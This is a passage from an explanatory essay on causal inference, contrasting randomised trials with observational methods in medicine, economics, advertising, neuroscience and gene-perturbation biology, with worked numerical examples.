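Hormone therapy for menopause did well on several of Hill's considerations. Oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, and many studies found less heart disease among women who took it. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, in which women who took oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the heart disease risk of other women. US prescriptions for hormone therapy had already risen from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. Cornfield's argument does little to rule out a hidden cause here. Nonusers had about 1.5 times the risk of users, so a hidden factor only slightly more than 1.5 times as common among nonusers could explain the whole difference if it raised the risk of heart disease enough. Lower wealth and less healthy habits were obvious candidates.

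The Women's Health Initiative tested the claim on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, giving the hormones to about half of them and a placebo to the rest. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. This means the rate of heart disease was 29% higher among women on hormones than among women on the placebo, or 7 extra cases a year per 10,000 women. The investigators stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years, mainly because breast cancer had also increased.

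Many people took this as proof that the observational studies had suffered from confounding. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested another explanation using the Nurses' Health Study, which had suggested a benefit. They treated its records as a series of trials. At each starting point they took the women who would have been eligible for the real trial, divided them by whether they began hormone therapy, and followed both groups from then on. This method can capture early harm that a comparison of long-term users with non-users can miss. A woman who has a heart attack soon after starting may die or stop the treatment, and so never become a long-term user.

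Analysed this way, the nurses' data gave a hazard ratio of 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole period. The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the two studies disagreed. If so, the studies answered different questions about a drug whose effect changes over time. *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* (Prentice, 2008) likewise reports that trials and observational studies agree on an early rise in heart disease.

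The reanalysis is still weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been, because its designers knew the trial's result. The interval for the first two years, 0.92 to 2.20, is also consistent with no effect. Trials and observational studies still differ on heart attacks. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies. Both kinds found more blood clots in the veins, but the observational studies found 21% fewer heart attacks among users. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying illness, which may account for some of the difference.

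### Job training

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether observational methods could reproduce the known result of an experiment. A US programme called National Supported Work had given up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, choosing at random who got a place. The programme raised men's 1978 earnings by $886 on average. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. Many of the estimates were large and negative, and tests of how well each model fitted the data didn't help to identify the good ones.

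The survey men were a poor comparison because they had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, against $3,000 for the trainees. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba kept only the survey men who resembled the trainees, and used a subset of trainees whose 1974 earnings were also available. Their estimates came close to the experimental result of $1,794 for that subset.

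Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reran the test with ten estimators, most of them newer than LaLonde's paper. Restricting the sample to comparable men made the methods agree with one another, but their estimates were not always near the experimental benchmark. With the first survey, nearly every estimate was near the benchmark, which was $1,911 for the restricted sample. With the second survey, the benchmark was $306 and all the estimates were negative, though too imprecise for the difference to be statistically significant. On LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern estimates were also negative.

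A researcher without an experiment might have noticed the problem from a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there cannot be one. The training took place after 1975, so it couldn't have changed 1975 earnings, but every method found a large negative "effect" on them, even in the restricted samples. The test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so a failure might only mean that those earnings are an important confounder, which the main analysis does adjust for. It could also mean that the groups differed in something nobody measured, such as perseverance. By contrast, Imbens and Xu found that a study of lottery winners, with six years of earlier earnings for each player, passed easily.

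A method can also estimate the average effect correctly but misjudge how the effect varies between people. In the unrestricted first survey, one method matched the average effect, but its estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. The same calculation on the experimental data gave a range from −$236 to $3,817.

### Drug trials rebuilt from insurance records

The essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* argues that most correlations come from shared causes, because indirect connections vastly outnumber direct ones in causal networks with many variables. Drawing on job-training comparisons like LaLonde's, it concludes that even the best correlational research is barely better than a coin flip at predicting experimental results. Observational studies of drugs have predicted them more accurately.

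The largest project of this kind is RCT-DUPLICATE, whose main results are in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023). The project used trial emulation, in which researchers design an observational study to copy the rules of a trial. The team chose 32 drug trials and searched US insurance claims for patients who met each trial's entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs it compared. They matched patients on their propensity score, the probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, estimated from more than 100 characteristics. To avoid adjusting the method until it gave the expected answer, they registered each plan before comparing outcomes between the drugs.

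The correlation between trial and database results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In 66% of pairs, the database estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval. Agreement was much higher when the database study could copy the trial closely, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 16 closest copies and 0.53 for the other 16. The team chose this split after seeing the results and had picked trials that looked possible to copy, so these figures are probably near the best case.

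Three trials show what adjustment can and cannot do:

| Trial | Database, before matching | Database, after matching | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

Matching removed most of the bias in LEADER and about half of it in SAVOR-TIMI. The database version of SAVOR-TIMI compared an expensive new drug with much cheaper ones in place of the placebo, and insurance claims are a poor guide to patients' income. In IMPACT, the trial and the database study disagreed for a different reason. Patients had to give up their existing treatment when they entered the trial, which can temporarily make them worse, and patients in ordinary care rarely do this. The two studies therefore measured different things, and the trial's answer isn't obviously more useful to a doctor.

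Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, examined 29 of the pairs and found that three differences in design accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance: treatment began in hospital, where the claims don't record it; patients had to stop an existing treatment when they entered the trial; or the drug worked slowly, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking such drugs too soon. The explanation is plausible, but they chose among 1,024 combinations of ten characteristics using only 29 pairs, so part of the fit may be due to chance.

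In a harder test, the team also forecast the results of seven trials before they were known. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, compare the forecasts with the results of the six trials that have since finished. Four of the six forecasts fell inside the trial's confidence interval, but one of these is weak evidence because the trial ended early and its interval was wide, from 0.59 to 2.79. One of the two misses was for a trial of blood thinners, although the team had counted its database study as a close copy of that trial. The database study favoured the same drug as the trial but understated its advantage, with a ratio of 0.67 against the trial's 0.44.

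Other groups have had more mixed results. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs from 49 studies and found a correlation of 0.58, or 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial most closely. On average, emulations were neither more nor less favourable to treatments than trials, but individual emulations had large errors in both directions. All the emulations came after the trial's publication, and only 35% of the studies had registered a protocol. Wang, Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues, in which observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment.

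### Advertising

Observational methods have performed poorly in online advertising, even though companies have detailed records on millions of people. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) studied the online marketplace eBay, which paid search engines to show its advertisements. A standard regression estimated the return on this spending at more than 1,600%, even after adjusting for date and region. When eBay switched the advertisements off in a sample of US regions and left them on elsewhere, the estimated return was −63%. Most of the people who clicked would have visited eBay anyway.

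Brett Gordon and colleagues compared observational estimates of advertising effects at Facebook with the results of 15 experiments (2019) and then 663 (2023). In the later study they used machine learning to adjust for over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, but still couldn't reliably recover the experimental results. The likely reason is that Facebook's software shows advertisements to the users it expects to respond, so the confounder is close to a forecast of the outcome. Doctors choosing between two drugs for the same illness know less about who will recover, and more of their reasons appear in the records. The size of the dataset matters less than whether it records why some people got the treatment and others didn't.

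### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who gets a treatment, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In London in the 1850s, two companies supplied water to the same streets, one from a part of the Thames polluted by sewage and the other from upstream. Which company served a house had little to do with its residents' wealth or habits. The physician John Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with the polluted water and 37 per 10,000 supplied from upstream.

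Economists have turned this idea into three standard designs. All are observational, because the researcher does not intervene. Each requires a narrower assumption than that the researcher has measured every confounder. A training programme with invented numbers can illustrate all three.

An instrumental variable affects who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a city holds a lottery for training places. Some winners never attend, and some losers find training elsewhere, so 60% of winners and 10% of losers end up trained. Winners later earn £500 a year more on average than losers. Winning led an extra 50 in every 100 people to train, so the average effect of training on them is £500 / 0.5 = £1,000 a year. This calculation assumes that winning did not put anyone off training and that the lottery affected earnings only through training. The second assumption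 would fail if, for example, winners also received a travel pass that helped them look for work. The result applies only to people whose training depended on the lottery.

A regression discontinuity compares people just either side of a cut-off. If the programme admits everyone who scores below 50 on a test, people with 49 and 51 are nearly alike except for the training. If those just below earn £20,800 and those just above earn £20,000, the effect at the cut-off is £800. This assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 50, which would be false if applicants could adjust their scores to get in. The design has agreed well with experiments. Duncan Chaplin and colleagues (2018) pooled 15 studies that also had a randomised result at the same cut-off and found an average discrepancy between the two results of less than 0.01 standard deviations, though individual studies had larger discrepancies.

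Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between groups. If average earnings rise from £18,000 to £20,000 in a city that introduces training, and from £21,000 to £22,200 in one that doesn't, the estimated effect is £2,000 − £1,200 = £800. The estimate is valid even if the cities differ in ways that stay constant, provided that their earnings would have risen by the same amount without the programme. This assumption often fails for training programmes, because people tend to enrol after a year of low earnings, known as the Ashenfelter dip, and their earnings would have recovered anyway. A researcher can check whether earnings in the two cities moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the programme.

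### Does an experiment require intervention?

Philosophers disagree about whether studies like Snow's count as real experiments. In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich argues against what she calls the received view, which holds that an experiment requires a researcher to act on the system and that experiments give better evidence than observation, other things being equal. She adds that the argument matters in practice because funding and prestige tend to go to fields that people regard as experimental.

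Her main opponent is the philosopher Samir Okasha. Suppose the hypothesis is that everything with property F also has property G. An experimenter gives an object F and then looks for G. The experimenter already knows that the object has F, so the hypothesis implies that it will have G. Finding G must therefore raise the probability of the hypothesis, and not finding G would refute it. Someone who comes across an object with both properties learns both facts at once. The hypothesis did not imply that this object would have F, so the discovery need not support the hypothesis.

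Mikhalevich replies that only the order of discovery matters. A zoologist can choose animals already known to be socially intelligent and then test whether they can reason about causes, without having made them intelligent. Mikhalevich accepts that intervention is convenient and lets researchers study things that would never occur by themselves, but she holds that control is what makes a study an experiment, and that nature or careful analysis can also provide it.

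Her reply to Okasha seems right, but it doesn't address confounding. The epidemiologists who studied hormone therapy knew which women took it before they learned who had heart attacks, and confounding still misled them. Her appeal to control does address confounding, and it explains why Snow's study is so much more convincing, but the kind of control matters. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody has thought of, whereas someone who relies on a natural experiment has to argue that the groups are alike.

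Part of the dispute is about what "intervention" means. Mikhalevich requires an intervention to be deliberate, and objects that if nature could intervene, the word would mean no more than causal influence. But James Woodward's four conditions for an intervention require much more than causal influence without mentioning a human agent. A water company that serves houses without regard to anything else that affects cholera comes close to meeting these conditions.

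### When people adapt to the policy

Even a correct causal estimate can stop being true once someone acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976 about the models that governments used to plan policy. His best-known example was the relationship between inflation and unemployment, which had tended to move in opposite directions. Some economists inferred that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

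Suppose that unemployment depends only on how far inflation exceeds what people expect:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%. Whenever it reaches 4%, employers mistake rising prices for rising demand and hire more workers, and unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. In the records, unemployment reliably falls half a point for each extra point of inflation. A government relying on this pattern would expect permanent 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 3%. But people come to expect 6%, employers stop mistaking rising prices for rising demand, and unemployment goes back to 5%.

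The mistake doesn't involve a confounder, and a randomised experiment wouldn't have prevented it. If a central bank drew each year's inflation at random from a range around 2%, people would still expect 2%, and the experiment would show the same half-point effect. That finding would hold for surprises under the old policy but not for the new policy.

Lucas proposed modelling what a policy change leaves alone, such as people's preferences and how they form expectations, and working out behaviour from that. This reintroduces strong assumptions, since preferences may also change and people may not form expectations as modelled. The critique also has less force for small or temporary changes, which people may not notice or think worth reacting to.

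## Inferring connections from recordings of brains and cells

A neuroscientist who records from a hundred neurons wants to know which of them influence which others. Any of the neurons may be both a cause and an effect, whereas researchers studying drugs or job training usually estimate how one treatment affects one outcome. Tracing the physical connections between neurons is slow and expensive, so researchers have long tried to infer them from recorded activity. Cell biologists similarly try to infer which genes influence which others from records of which genes are active.

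### Tuning curves and functional connectivity

A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds, on average, to different values of one feature of a stimulus, such as the colour of a light. The experimenter chooses the colours, so the curve records the results of an intervention and can show that colour affects the neuron. Mehler and Kording (2018) note in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* that the curve doesn't show how the brain computes the response. It also doesn't show whether the animal uses the response. For example, a neuron could respond strongly to red without affecting whether a monkey picks the red fruit.

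Functional connectivity is a statistical association between the activity of two neurons or brain regions, most simply their correlation. The correlation can have the opposite sign from the effect one neuron has on the other. Suppose neuron A fires about 20 times a second and neuron B about 5 times when an animal is alert, and these rates swap when it is drowsy. Within each state, extra firing by A makes B fire more. Someone who pooled the recordings without knowing the animal's state would find a negative correlation and might conclude that A inhibits B.

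Partial correlation, a common refinement, measures the association that remains when other recorded activity is held constant. Kass, Bong and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of interacting neural populations*, explain it with three brain regions. If the correlation between regions 1 and 2 disappears once region 3 is held constant, their association comes entirely from their separate relationships with region 3, provided that no other region matters. This doesn't establish the direction of influence, because the same pattern appears whether region 3 drives both of the others or passes influence from one to the other.

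### Granger causality and a hidden input

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, uses timing to give the links a direction. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what the past of Y and of the other recorded variables can do. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* gives the usual form for neurons:

X_i(t) = Σ_j Σ_k A_ji(k) X_j(t − k) + ε_i(t)

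Here the activity of neuron i at time t is a weighted sum of the earlier activity of every recorded neuron, up to some maximum delay, plus noise. Neuron j Granger-causes neuron i if at least one of the weights A_ji(k) on neuron j's earlier activity is not zero.

This can go wrong when an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones. Suppose an unrecorded neuron, Z, fires at random in half of all milliseconds. Neuron X copies Z one millisecond later and neuron Y copies it two milliseconds later, each with a 20% chance of error. No connection joins X and Y. A guess about Y based on Y's own past is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. But the state of X one millisecond earlier reflects the same signal from Z, so it matches Y in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Y's past doesn't help to predict X, so the method reports a one-way link from X to Y. But if an experimenter forced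 X to fire in every millisecond, Y would still fire in only half of them.

Recording Z accurately would remove the false link, because Z predicts Y correctly 80% of the time and X then adds nothing to the prediction. If the electrode misreads Z in 10% of milliseconds, the false link returns. When the record shows Z firing, Y fires in 78% of the cases where X also fired and 62% of the cases where X didn't.

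*Qualitative Approximations to Causality* points out that Granger's original definition assumed access to "all the information in the universe" up to the time in question. Researchers usually have only the variables they recorded. Some newer methods can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but according to *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026), these methods still can't recover the hidden process or its connections.

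Slow sampling, delayed signals and noise cause further errors. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* warns that measuring a daily process weekly can change the inferred structure, and that the method may miss real causes when a system has little randomness. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is especially difficult because it measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity. *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* (Wen, Rangarajan and Ding, 2013) lists three obstacles: blood-response delays that differ between regions, slow sampling and noise. If one region's blood response is slow enough, that region may appear to follow another that it drives.

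### What the word "connectivity" implies

Mehler and Kording argue that hidden inputs like Z are normal in neuroscience, because researchers typically record a few hundred neurons out of millions or billions. In their simplified model, the activity of N neurons at each moment depends linearly on their activity a moment earlier, which takes N² weights to describe. Recording K signals gives K² correlations between the signals and their values a moment earlier. With 1,000 neurons and 100 recorded signals, there are only 10,000 correlations to determine a million weights. Connections between unrecorded neurons also affect all of those correlations, and recording for longer doesn't solve the problem.

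The adjustment and front-door formulas don't solve the problem either. The adjustment formula would require recordings of all the neurons that confound the relationship, and the front-door formula would require recordings of all those that carry the influence. Either set could include millions of neurons. Mehler and Kording also cite a simulation in which leaving 20% of the neurons out of the recording cut the quality of the reconstruction from 100% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

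Strong hidden inputs almost certainly exist in the brain, so neuroscientists can't argue, as smoking researchers could, that a hidden factor strong enough to explain a correlation is unlikely.

Mehler and Kording blame part of the confusion on vocabulary. Terms such as "connectivity", "information flow" and "Granger causality" suggest mechanisms, although the methods measure correlations or improvements in prediction. One of their examples is a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote, which said these methods had revealed a great deal about interactions between brain structures. It could have said that the activity of some neurons predicts the activity of others well. The wording matters most when researchers suggest stimulating a region to control a network or treat a disease, because that requires knowing the effect of an intervention.

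Critics complain that Granger causality doesn't track the strength of the underlying connections. Barrett and Barnett (2013) reply in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism* that it measures how much prediction error falls when one takes X into account, and was never meant to measure the mechanism. This seems a fair defence of the method as a measure of prediction. But they also call this reduction in error a causal effect, and in the example above, intervening on X has no effect even though prediction really does improve from 50% to 68%.

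Practical uses are less disputed. Mehler and Kording accept that correlations between regions may serve as biomarkers, for example to distinguish subtypes of depression, because a biomarker only has to predict. Kass and colleagues say that arrows in diagrams of brain regions usually represent prediction, but that partial correlations can indicate how much of an association involves a third region. In exceptional cases, timing does support a causal claim. If connections are sparse and recording is fast enough, one neuron may respond to another too quickly for the signal to have taken an indirect route.

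### False connections when every neuron is recorded

Recording every neuron would remove the problem of hidden neurons, but the inferred connections could still be wrong. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, used simulations, where the true connections are known, to test inference methods on recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back on one another. Even with unlimited data from every cell, sophisticated methods were biased towards inferring connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

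*Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (Medical Xpress, 2020) describes a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connection strengths to the others. The pattern was shaped like a Mexican hat, with a central peak and a dip on either side. Das and Fiete kept this pattern fixed and scaled all the strengths up or down together. Weak connections represented networks that process sensory input, and strong ones represented networks that hold memories. With strong connections, the network generated many activity patterns, and a wide range of methods inferred links that did not exist.

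The methods fail at what statisticians call explaining away. If neuron A drives both B and C, B and C will be correlated, and a good method should attribute the correlation to A. To do this, it has to predict correctly how B and C respond to A. Das and Fiete found that explaining away fails when the method's model differs from the network's true dynamics, a mismatch they consider inevitable with real brains.

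More data doesn't fix the error that comes from wrongly assuming straight-line responses. Suppose the activity of A is 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and B and C both respond with its square, 0, 1 or 4, plus a little independent noise. A method that assumes straight-line responses will fit the line 2A − ⅓, which predicts −⅓, 1⅔ and 3⅔. Apart from the noise, B and C both exceed the prediction by ⅓ when A is 0 or 2 and fall short by ⅔ when A is 1. B and C therefore still vary together after the method has accounted for A, so it adds a false connection between them. A longer recording would only make that connection look more certain.

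When the model does match, inference can work well even from sparse recordings. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* reports a simulation of 50 neurons over 5.5 hours in which the method observed only two neurons at each time step. The pairs changed over time, so every neuron was observed at some point. The inferred connection strengths had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ones, and the method got the sign wrong for only 4 of the 448 connections.

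Das and Fiete's remedy is to push the network far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input and record what happens shortly afterwards. Fiete's laboratory, in *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), explains that this would avoid the need to stimulate and track many individual neurons. Das and Fiete suggest that, with enough of this data, even simple correlations could estimate connections much better than sophisticated methods applied to normal activity. This is probably because indirect influences take time to spread through the network, so early activity reflects direct connections more. The remedy only partly defends observation, because the suppressive input is an intervention, although a much cruder one than setting each neuron separately. The evidence for the remedy comes from simulations.

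Researchers can't easily check connections inferred from real brains. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* reports that connection strengths inferred from recordings of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, resemble those of real synapses. Most possible connections are absent, a few are very strong, and positive and negative ones are balanced. The paper warns that the inferred connections may still reflect the influence of unrecorded neurons. A realistic overall pattern is weak evidence about any particular connection, so researchers have stimulated neurons one at a time in the worm *C. elegans*.

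### Predicting the effect of switching genes off

Cell biology allows a more direct test, because researchers can record the activity of thousands of genes in one cell and, across many cells, intervene on hundreds of them. They use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each cell and then measure the activity of the others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two such datasets of about 163,000 human cells each, one covering 622 genes in leukaemia cells and the other 383 genes in retinal cells. Only about 7% of the cells had no gene turned down.

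They gave eight methods only the unperturbed cells and four others both perturbed and unperturbed cells. Nobody knows the true network, so they tested the inferred links on held-out cells. For a link from gene A to gene B, they checked how much B changed when A was turned down. They also estimated how many real effects each method missed. The four methods with interventional data did no better than the others, contrary to theoretical expectations. One of them, GIES, did not beat GES, the version of the same algorithm that uses only observational data.

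This probably reflects the limits of the algorithms more than the value of the data. Most of the algorithms could not process all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues had to divide the genes into groups, and a gene in one group can then be a hidden confounder for genes in another. Most also could not represent feedback loops, which are common in cells.

*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that produced better methods. One of the joint winners on the leukaemia cells calculated how much the average activity of gene B differed between unperturbed cells and cells with gene A turned down. The average effect along its 1,000 strongest links was 0.590, compared with 0.133 for GRNBoost, a popular method that looks for genes that predict one another. However, GRNBoost missed fewer effects, and the test favours the winner because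 it measures nearly the same quantity that the winner calculates. The winner's method also can't distinguish direct from indirect effects, or estimate the effects of genes that nobody has turned down.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, found that more principled methods work well in easy conditions. In simulations of ten genes without measurement noise, two of these methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, against 0.53 for a newer version of GRNBoost. On real melanoma cells with 221 perturbed genes, for any pair of methods, at most 4.8% of the links proposed by either one were proposed by both. The simple difference in averages again scored highest.

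Predicting the effects of new interventions is harder. Developers hoped that foundation models for cells, which are large neural networks trained on gene-activity records from millions of cells, would learn enough about how genes relate to make such predictions. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods.

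The first test used an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained further on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used to predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. Every model had a larger error than a baseline that added the effects of the two single genes and used no data on pairs. In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of reducing the activity of genes that were not perturbed in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average across the perturbations in the training data.

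All the models in these tests had received some interventional data, so the results don't show how well observation alone would do. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put what two foundation models had learned about genes into their linear model, it did only slightly better than with random numbers. A linear model that had learned from perturbations in a separate dataset, which came from a different cell type in two of the three tests, consistently beat everything else. Three tests are few, but they suggest that past interventions, even in another kind of cell, are more useful for predicting the effects of new ones than a much larger body of observations.

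Training on interventional data does not guarantee success either. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes and Undermine Causal Gene Regulatory Network Recovery*, Alwani and Wang reconstructed gene networks from the predictions of four models. The three models from before 2025 did not significantly beat a linear regression trained only on unperturbed cells. The newer model, STATE, did, but it still missed more than half of the real links.

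Other comparisons are more favourable. *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models* tested nine models on 17 datasets with 24 measures of success, and found that foundation models often beat simpler methods but tended to predict average responses. The choice of measure matters a lot because turning down almost any gene may put cells under similar stress. A model could then score well by predicting that shared response every time, without having learned what any particular gene does.

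## Lesion and stimulation experiments in biology

Recordings of brains and cells leave many explanations open, so biologists often remove a part, or switch it on, and see what changes. The oldest evidence of this kind comes from brain injuries. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* cites the speech centres that Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke identified in the nineteenth century, after finding that patients with damage there could no longer speak fluently or understand speech. Illness caused the damage, so these cases were natural experiments. In animals, researchers make the damage, called a lesion, themselves.

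Other methods are more precise or more temporary than lesions. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on hearing, describes a range from permanent lesions, through drugs and cooling, whose effects last minutes or hours, to optogenetics, which can be timed to the millisecond. In optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch those neurons on or off. Geneticists can disable a gene permanently by altering the DNA (a knockout) or reduce the amount of working RNA or protein it produces (a knockdown).

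### What removing or adding a part can show

Geneticists call a gene necessary for a process if disabling it stops the process. They call it sufficient if boosting its activity makes the process happen more than usual, or at an unusual time or place. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, argue that such tests stop researchers from wasting years on by-products. Biologists studying the body's daily clock spent a long time on genes and proteins whose daily rise and fall only reflected the clock. Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer then found a gene that is part of the clock by looking for mutant flies with abnormal rhythms.

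A single lesion can still mislead. Suppose damage to region A cuts a patient's score on recognising faces from 90% to 60% but leaves reading at 90%. Region A may be specialised for faces, or recognising faces may be harder than reading, so that any brain damage affects it first. If a second patient, with damage to region B, reads badly but recognises faces well, that rules out the second explanation, because recognising faces can't be both harder and easier than reading. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It shows that the two tasks depend on different things, but not that each has its own mechanism. One fault in a car's steering may prevent left turns and another right turns, although a single mechanism does both.

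### An atlas of responses in the worm

The worm *C. elegans* is a good test case for stimulation because biologists have its connectome, a map of the physical connections between its neurons. The map doesn't show how strong each connection is, and often not whether it excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the responses of the others. They chose the neurons in a mostly random order so that no hidden input determined which one became active.

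The experiment covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the worm's head. Of these, 1,310 pairs (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response, and Randi and colleagues call them functionally connected. The phrase has a causal meaning here, unlike "functional connectivity" in studies that only record neural activity. Many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate test for being reliably unresponsive, so the other 94% can't all be counted as unconnected. The number of trials per pair ranged from 1 to 59.

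The responses include signals that travel through intermediate neurons. Functionally connected neurons were an average of 2.1 steps apart by the shortest route through the wiring. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition can only be seen in neurons that were already active.

Randi and colleagues then used the connectome to predict the responses. They simulated the network with connection strengths based on the number of synapses, signs estimated from gene activity, and common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall fit was poor. R² was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every pair the average response. Many pairs joined directly by a synapse did not respond to each other. Adjusting the strengths and signs to fit the measurements,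 without adding any connections, improved the fit, but it was still poor.

One reason the worms' responses differ from the wiring diagram is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. To test this, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need for much of this signalling. The mutants had a smaller share of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID activated several neurons that, according to the wiring diagram, should not have responded. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent.

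They also found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably unresponsive in the mutants. These pairs are candidates for purely non-synaptic signalling. More pairs probably use non-synaptic signalling, because the test misses those that also signal through synapses. The mutation is a lifelong intervention, though. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, warns that an animal without a gene may develop a differently built brain, so a missing response doesn't necessarily mean that the gene controls it directly. The RID result is stronger than most because the neurons that responded also carry receptors for chemicals that RID produces.

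Finally, Randi and colleagues tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this badly, and the simulation based on the connectome did somewhat better. The measured responses to stimulation did best, especially when the simulation drove a particular set of six neurons, although choosing those six for their fit slightly inflates the result. The responses to stimulation thus partly explained the activity of unstimulated worms, but recordings of that activity alone would not have revealed them.

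The atlas also has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain moves at less than a fifth of the normal speed even when free, so its signalling may be unusual too. Responses varied between trials and between worms, sometimes in sign. Randi and colleagues stimulated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas can't show what happens when two inputs combine.

### Redundancy

Combinations matter because a part can be important without being necessary. Take a system that produces an output if either A or B is active, and compare it with one that needs both:

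| Experiment | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both active | Output | Output |
| Remove A | Output | No output |
| Remove B | Output | No output |
| Remove both | No output | No output |
| Start with both silent and activate A | Output | No output |
| Start with both silent and activate B | Output | No output |

In the first system, either A or B can trigger the output, like the two components that could each trigger a refusal, so removing one alone changes nothing. Removing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical, since a system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Activating parts one at a time finds A and B quickly. It would also find a third part that can trigger the output but is never active in normal life, so activation shows what a part can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

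Two brain regions, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, both connect to the circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either makes the eyes jump. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, permanently removing one region impairs these movements only temporarily, while removing both causes a lasting impairment. The temporary impairment suggests that the remaining region needs time to take over, so the pattern partly reflects compensation. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports a similar pattern in mice over much shorter times, with larger effects from silencing two movement areas together than from silencing either alone.

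Removing one gene at a time also misses much of what genes do. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, cite a finding that only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory. Some of the rest probably matter only in harsher conditions, but some have a backup that can make up for their loss.

### Temporary and permanent removal

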